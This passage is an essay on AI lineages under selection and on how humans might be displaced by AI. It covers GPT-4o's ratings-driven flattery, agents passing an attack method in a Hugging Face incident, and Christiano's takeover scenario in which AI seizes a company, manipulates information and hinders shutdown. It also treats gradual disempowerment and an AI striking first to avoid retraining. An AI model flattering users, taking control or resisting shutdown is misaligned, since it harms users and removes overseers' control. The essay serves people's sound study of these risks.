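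Judging each new model separately may not be enough. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that variation, selection and inheritance can turn a local failure into a lasting one, and recommends assessing whole lines of descent as well as individual systems. Suppose each version is 2% more likely than its parent to conceal a mistake. An inspector might reasonably ignore such a small change, but after 35 versions the system would be about twice as likely to conceal a mistake as the original.

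### Evidence from systems in use

GPT-4o, once the main model in ChatGPT, went through something resembling selection in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people excessively, even about terrible ideas, so users had helped select a trait that was bad for them. OpenAI removed the trait by withdrawing the update within days.

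The episode also counts against Boudry's claim that nothing about a deployed language model's future propagation depends on how well it deceives anyone. If users reward flattering answers and a company trains the next version on their ratings, success at misleading people affects what the next version is like.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users objected that the company soon brought the old model back for paying customers. Hendrycks had predicted that people would resist losing AIs they had become attached to. Users' attachment kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for only a few more months, until OpenAI removed it in February 2026.

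In the Hugging Face break-in, agents passed a method of attack to one another in messages. This is closer to the spread of an idea through a human population, and it can happen within hours because nobody has to build a new model. It was not natural selection among the agents, because OpenAI had launched them and those that joined the attack did not leave more successors than the others.

Researchers can study selection more carefully in simulations. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.6, evolved the prompts of language models in an artificial market. Such an experiment can show which traits a given set of market rules rewards, but real customers and regulators may reward different ones.

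There is no evidence yet that a harmful trait has become more common over many generations of deployed AI because it makes people copy the systems that have it. To find such evidence, researchers would have to measure how common the trait is, weighting each system by how much people use it, and work out which systems descend from which. They would also have to show that the trait itself causes the extra copying. If the most deceptive models are also the most capable, customers may choose them for their ability, and the deception will spread too. Developers could then remove the deception without losing customers, which they couldn't do if the deception made the models sell. AI companies hold most of the records needed for such a study, but open models are an easier place to start because many are published with the name of the model they came from.

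## Whether humans would lose out to more intelligent AI

Greater intelligence alone doesn't determine whether humans would lose out to AI, or how, though people who fear superintelligence often compare it to a superior species that displaces a weaker one. AI could overpower people in open conflict, outbid them for land and energy, or do so much of the work that governments and markets no longer have to serve them.

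### A comparison from 1863

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler traced "mechanical life" from the lever and the pulley to the machines of his day, and thought it was developing much faster than animals ever had. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and thought the machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us. But he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. *Babbage Meets Darwin* counts at least three writers who discussed self-reproducing, evolving machines at length in the twenty years after 1860.

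Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Robot* (1999) that species almost never survive an encounter with a superior competitor. When a land bridge joined the Americas, he said, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. He argued that robot industries in a completely free market would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space.

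The American example is more complicated than Moravec suggested. Many of the southern mammals that disappeared weren't marsupials, and some marsupial-like predators seem to have died out before their northern rivals arrived. Opossums, porcupines and armadillos spread north and still live in North America. A group that is more successful overall can displace many of its rivals but not all of them.

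Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is more about control than extinction. His "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Gorillas still exist, but their future depends on what people allow. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton compares present AI to a cute tiger cub whose owner needs to be sure it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up.

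Christiano said in his Toronto lectures that humanity has created a second species, more numerous and more intelligent than ours, and that conflict between the two will probably intensify, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026). This description fits his forecast better than it fits present AI, for which it is premature because today's systems still lack some ordinary human abilities.

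### What made humans dominant

Individual intelligence explains only part of human power. People with brains like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time there were at most a few million of them, living as hunter-gatherers. Farming, writing and science increased human power much more than any later change in the brain did.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to apes and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did no better than chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but about twice as well on tasks that involved learning from others or understanding them. Learning from others lets each generation start with what earlier ones discovered. In 1861, the explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers had found a local food plant, but didn't know how to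 prepare it safely.

A larger population is also an advantage, because it has more people who might invent something and more who can remember it. There are about eight billion humans and a few hundred thousand gorillas, so even an exceptionally intelligent gorilla would have little chance of changing the balance of power between the two species.

This history is some comfort, because an AI that outthought any one person would still have to compete with a whole civilisation. But developers train AI on the culture we have already built, and they can make as many copies of the AI as their chips allow. Hinton gives another reason to expect AI to accumulate knowledge quickly. Digital copies of a network can learn different things and then combine the changes to their internal numbers, whereas people have to explain things to each other one sentence at a time. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton*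 (2026) reports that he considers digital computation inherently superior to biological computation.

AI differs from a rival species in other ways. People design AI systems, choose which ones are copied and own the resources they run on, at least for now. Gorillas never had that kind of control over humans. Members of a species also tend to share interests because they share genes, while two AI systems might serve rival companies and work against each other.

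Human treatment of gorillas has varied as well. People reduced their numbers by hunting them and clearing their forests, mostly for meat or land. More recently, conservation helped mountain gorillas recover from a few hundred in the 1980s to over a thousand. The stronger side's values therefore matter a great deal, but the gorillas could not influence them.

### Open conflict

In the kind of takeover Christiano has in mind, a president trying to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano and Wiblin divide the advantages AI might have into hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

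Numbers and speed would add to all of them. According to BetaKit, Christiano said that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could have billions of AI systems within four years that outperform the best humans and think far faster. A billion systems that each worked ten times as fast as a person would do as much thinking in a day as ten billion people.

Paul Christiano's scenario starts with AI taking control of one company. It then spreads through the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, and each gain makes the next one easier. The AI would avoid fighting people if it could distract them or tamper with the information they rely on. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that Christiano thinks humanity would find it very hard to win an open fight against the systems that might exist in six to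 18 months.

The usual objection is that intelligence is not the same as power. The most intelligent people rarely run countries, and carrying out a plan takes money, equipment and cooperation. A plan can also fail because of a fact its author couldn't have known. Jerry Kaplan, a technology entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, argues that AI may already have reached something like AGI, but he thinks it is about as likely to wipe out humanity as aliens are to land tomorrow. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he calls extinction by AI a made-up risk that people know from films, unlike biological or nuclear war.

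The objection is right that a very intelligent system with no money, access or allies might achieve little. But people keep giving AI systems all three. An agent that runs a company's computers already has a kind of power without being elected. A fear's origin in fiction is also no evidence about the risk, since films depict real dangers too, such as engineered pandemics.

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the Spanish conquest of Mexico is a precedent for a small group taking over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed with about 500 soldiers who were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. He had better weapons and more experience of conquest, and tens of thousands of local people who hated Aztec rule fought alongside him. Smallpox also killed much of the population, so nobody can say how much he would have achieved without it. Still, the conquest shows that a society can fall while most of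 its members are alive and many of them are helping the invader.

A lack of real-world experience may limit AI less than it seems to. Patel reports that Christiano thinks people could have very little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. No such system exists, so nobody has tested this. Robots' poor record with ordinary physical work is a reason to doubt it, though a system wouldn't need robots to hack computers or persuade people.

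Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people disagree with Christiano mainly over whether an incident like the one at Hugging Face could escalate. He says it might stop because the AI has got its high score and has no further goal, because the AI decides that going further is too risky, or because people notice in time. If a takeover needs five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, a single attempt succeeds about 3% of the time. Twenty independent attempts would give a 47% chance of at least one success, but real attempts wouldn't be independent, because each failure would teach people what to look for.

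People could try to switch the AI off. That would be simple if it ran in one data centre and the owner was willing. It would be much harder if AI ran hospitals, banks and armies, because any country that switched its systems off would be at a disadvantage until its rivals did the same. Christiano expects AI to interfere with attempts to agree on a shutdown. Other AI systems might help defend people, and the outcome could depend on how many of those systems people could trust.

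### Competition for the same resources

AI could also displace people by using resources they need, even if it had no goal of harming them. Ecologists call the basic idea competitive exclusion: two species that depend on the same limiting resource in the same way can't coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* together in tubes, and one always died out. When he paired one of them with a third species, both survived, because they fed in different parts of the tube.

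The standard model of competition between two populations can describe people and AI:

growth rate of people = r × (1 − (N + αM)/K)

growth rate of AI = s × (1 − (M + βN)/L).

N is the number of people and M the number of AI systems. K is how many people the available resources could support without AI, and L is how many AI systems they could support without people. Each AI system uses up resources that could support α people, and each person uses up resources that could support β AI systems. The constants r and s are the growth rates when resources are plentiful.

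Both populations survive in a stable balance if αL is less than K and βK is less than L. Even at its full size, each population must leave enough for a few of the other. Suppose the world could support 10 billion people or 100 billion AI systems, and that β is 1.

| Share of one person's resources that each AI uses (α) | People in the long run | AI systems in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 90 billion |
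| 0.02 | 8.2 billion | 92 billion |
| 0.05 | 5.3 billion | 95 billion |
| 0.1 or more | None | 100 billion |

Neither r nor s appears in the conditions, so AI's ability to multiply quickly would bring the result sooner but, in this model, wouldn't change who survives. The size of L does matter, because if new factories and power stations let the world support a trillion AI systems, even an α of 0.01 would be enough to eliminate people. AI that ran on resources people hardly use, such as sunlight in space, would have a much lower α.

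The model's populations take whatever they can reach. People own land, make laws and trade, and economists have an old argument that trade can benefit even someone who is worse at everything. Suppose a person and an AI with a robot body can each spend a day on repairs or on designs:

| | Repairs in a day | Or designs in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 1 |
| AI | 20 | 100 |

Suppose an AI can finish 100 designs or 20 repairs in a day, while a person can finish one design or ten repairs. The AI is faster at both, but a repair takes it as long as five designs, while a repair takes the person only a tenth as long as a design. If the person does one repair for the AI in exchange for one design, the person spends a tenth of a day to get a design that would have taken them a whole day. The AI spends a hundredth of a day to get a repair that would have taken it a twentieth. Both gain because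 the person has a comparative advantage in repairs.

This argument doesn't show that the person would earn enough to live on. The AI buys repairs because its time is scarce, but its time is less scarce if its owner can run more copies. Suppose an AI and its robot use 20 kilowatt-hours of energy a day and do 20 repairs, while a person does ten repairs a day and needs 100 kilowatt-hours for food, housing and everything else. Ignoring the cost of building the robot, each AI repair uses one kilowatt-hour, so nobody will pay a person more than the price of one kilowatt-hour per repair. The person's ten repairs would then cover at most a tenth of their daily needs. The energy that supports one person could instead run five AIs, which would do 100 repairs a day.

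The person still has a comparative advantage and would still be worse off without trade. They could afford 50 designs a day, since designs are now very cheap, but they could not afford enough food. Something like this happened to working horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, but using a tractor cost less than the land and labour needed to keep a horse.

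Unlike horses, people can own things. Someone whose land supplies 200 kilowatt-hours a day can live on half and rent out the rest, however little their own work is worth. Others could live on income from shares, taxes on AI companies or public payments. For this reason, Moravec thought taxes would give people some temporary relief. That relief would last as long as governments kept collecting the taxes and paying people who had no other income.

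### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing so. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human labour and thought. This second protection is easy to overlook because we have never lived without it.

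| System | What it needs from people now | What could change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers, who earn about 60% of US GDP and spend most of it as consumers | Income goes mainly to owners of AI, or to the AI systems themselves, and production follows their demand |
| State | Taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police | A government can pay its bills and keep order without most citizens' support |
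| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | Ideas that harm people can keep spreading because AI spreads them |

Humans could lose out even if no AI seeks power. Hendrycks describes how competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, and countries face the same pressure, since one that keeps people in charge of its defence worries about a faster rival. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that live on oil money often give their citizens less influence because they don't depend on their taxes. They add that human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, a limit on rulers that an automated force might remove.

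Losses in one system can weaken the others. AI companies can use their profits to lobby governments and shape public opinion. If the state taxes those profits to give everyone an income, people have money again but rely on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, where they can't meet their basic needs. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share that goes to workers falls from 60% to 6%. Total wages don't change, but if AI owners then bid up the price of land and energy, those wages buy fewer necessities. A family might have unlimited entertainment and excellent medical advice but be unable to afford a home.

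The oil states are weaker evidence than they seem. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. Retired people also have great political influence in many countries, but they live among people who work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their position doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody were needed.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead cause unrest, new laws or a collapse in demand that stops investment in AI. People would then stop losing influence, although a state that had already automated its police could ignore unrest more easily.

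AI that faithfully served its users could also warn them and help them coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system do what its owner wants isn't enough, because an owner under competitive pressure may want something that weakens people as a group. A firm's AI might correctly advise that sacking everyone would be bad for society but that keeping them would ruin the firm. Such advice would help most while people could still agree on binding rules. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, so that people can see the change while they can still reverse it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

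### Dependence, bargaining and care

Butler expected machines to treat us kindly because they would depend on us. Machines still depend on us, but this will protect us only until robots can run the mines, power stations and chip factories. It also protects our lives better than our freedom, just as farmers who depended on horses fed them well but decided what the horses did.

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want to make peace worthwhile through law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that people and capable AI systems with different goals could be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch an AI off or retrain it, and the AI can try to prevent them by striking first. In this invented example, the payoff to people comes first:

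| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get from peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Both sides could then trade for years, and would lose that income by attacking. If future trade adds 3 to the value of lasting peace for each side, peace is worth 6, while a surprise attack is still worth 5. Neither side has a reason to attack as long as it expects the other to keep the peace.

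The proposal works only if trade with people remains valuable and the law binds the stronger side. If AI could get a payoff of 8 by taking everything, it would attack again. Comparative advantage helps keep trade with people valuable while AI labour is scarce, but the energy example shows how the value of human work could shrink. Property rights could also speed up gradual disempowerment, because AI systems would buy land and energy legally. The proposal is therefore most promising when AI is roughly as powerful as people, because both sides then have a lot to lose.

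Hinton would rather have AI care about us even when it gains nothing by it. At a conference in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct, because a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Evolution took millions of years to produce that instinct, and he admitted he didn't know how to build it into a machine. But his proposal addresses the case where trade fails, because a mother doesn't feed her baby in exchange for its work.

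A mother often overrules her baby for its own good, but the baby eventually grows up. People under a maternal superintelligence might be safe but never take charge again. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's maternal framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

### Pressure on people to change

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024), Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at the University of New South Wales, considers how everyday use of AI, rather than conquest by it, might affect human evolution. He suggests that AI could affect who has children with whom, for example through dating services and artificial companions. Humans might also evolve smaller brains as they leave more of their memory and thinking to computers. Any such effects would be very slow.

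The 5% advantage that took a trait from 1% to half of all AI systems in 94 rounds of copying would need some 2,500 years to do the same in people, because a human generation is about 27 years. Even extreme selection takes at least one generation. Breeders estimate the change in a trait as

change per generation = heritability × selection differential,

where the selection differential is how far the parents' average is above the population's. If only people in the upper half of IQ scores had children, the parents would average 12 points above the rest. With a heritability of 0.5, their children would score about 6 points higher. A child born in 2027 would reach adulthood around 2045, long after most of the dates in the current alarm.

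Parents who use IVF could select embryos for intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten could raise IQ by up to about 11 points if genetic prediction became good enough. Later work with actual genetic scores found gains of only about 3 points. Either way, the children would need two decades to grow up.

Devices can change faster than genes. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported a brain implant that let a woman who had lost her speech produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The implant gave her a way to speak but didn't make her think faster. A better connection to AI would help people follow what it was doing, but they would still be the slowest part of the system.

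In chess, teams of people and programs could beat programs playing alone for some years after Deep Blue's victory, but as the programs improved, the human contribution shrank to almost nothing. People can still decide whether to play chess, and they may keep a role for longer in work where their own wishes define success.

The biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence between people and AI could join them into a single unit on which natural selection acts. They compare this to the origin of complex cells, when one microbe came to live inside another and its descendants became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food. AI systems already influence whom people choose as partners, one of the early mechanisms the two biologists point to, according to the German science news service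 Informationsdienst Wissenschaft.

For AI to become part of an individual, rather than a tool people depend on, human–AI combinations would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, as the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains. Rainey doesn't predict that they will. An AI assistant would come close to meeting these conditions if parents handed it down to their children and it affected how many children they had. At present, millions of unrelated people use the same few models, and companies replace those models every few months, so families have little AI to pass down. Rainey treats centralised AI like this, which influences people but doesn't reproduce with them, as a separate route from AI lineages that live in symbiosis with human lineages.

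Such a union could take many generations and wouldn't have to be equal. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria with hundreds or thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have 37 and can't live outside a cell.
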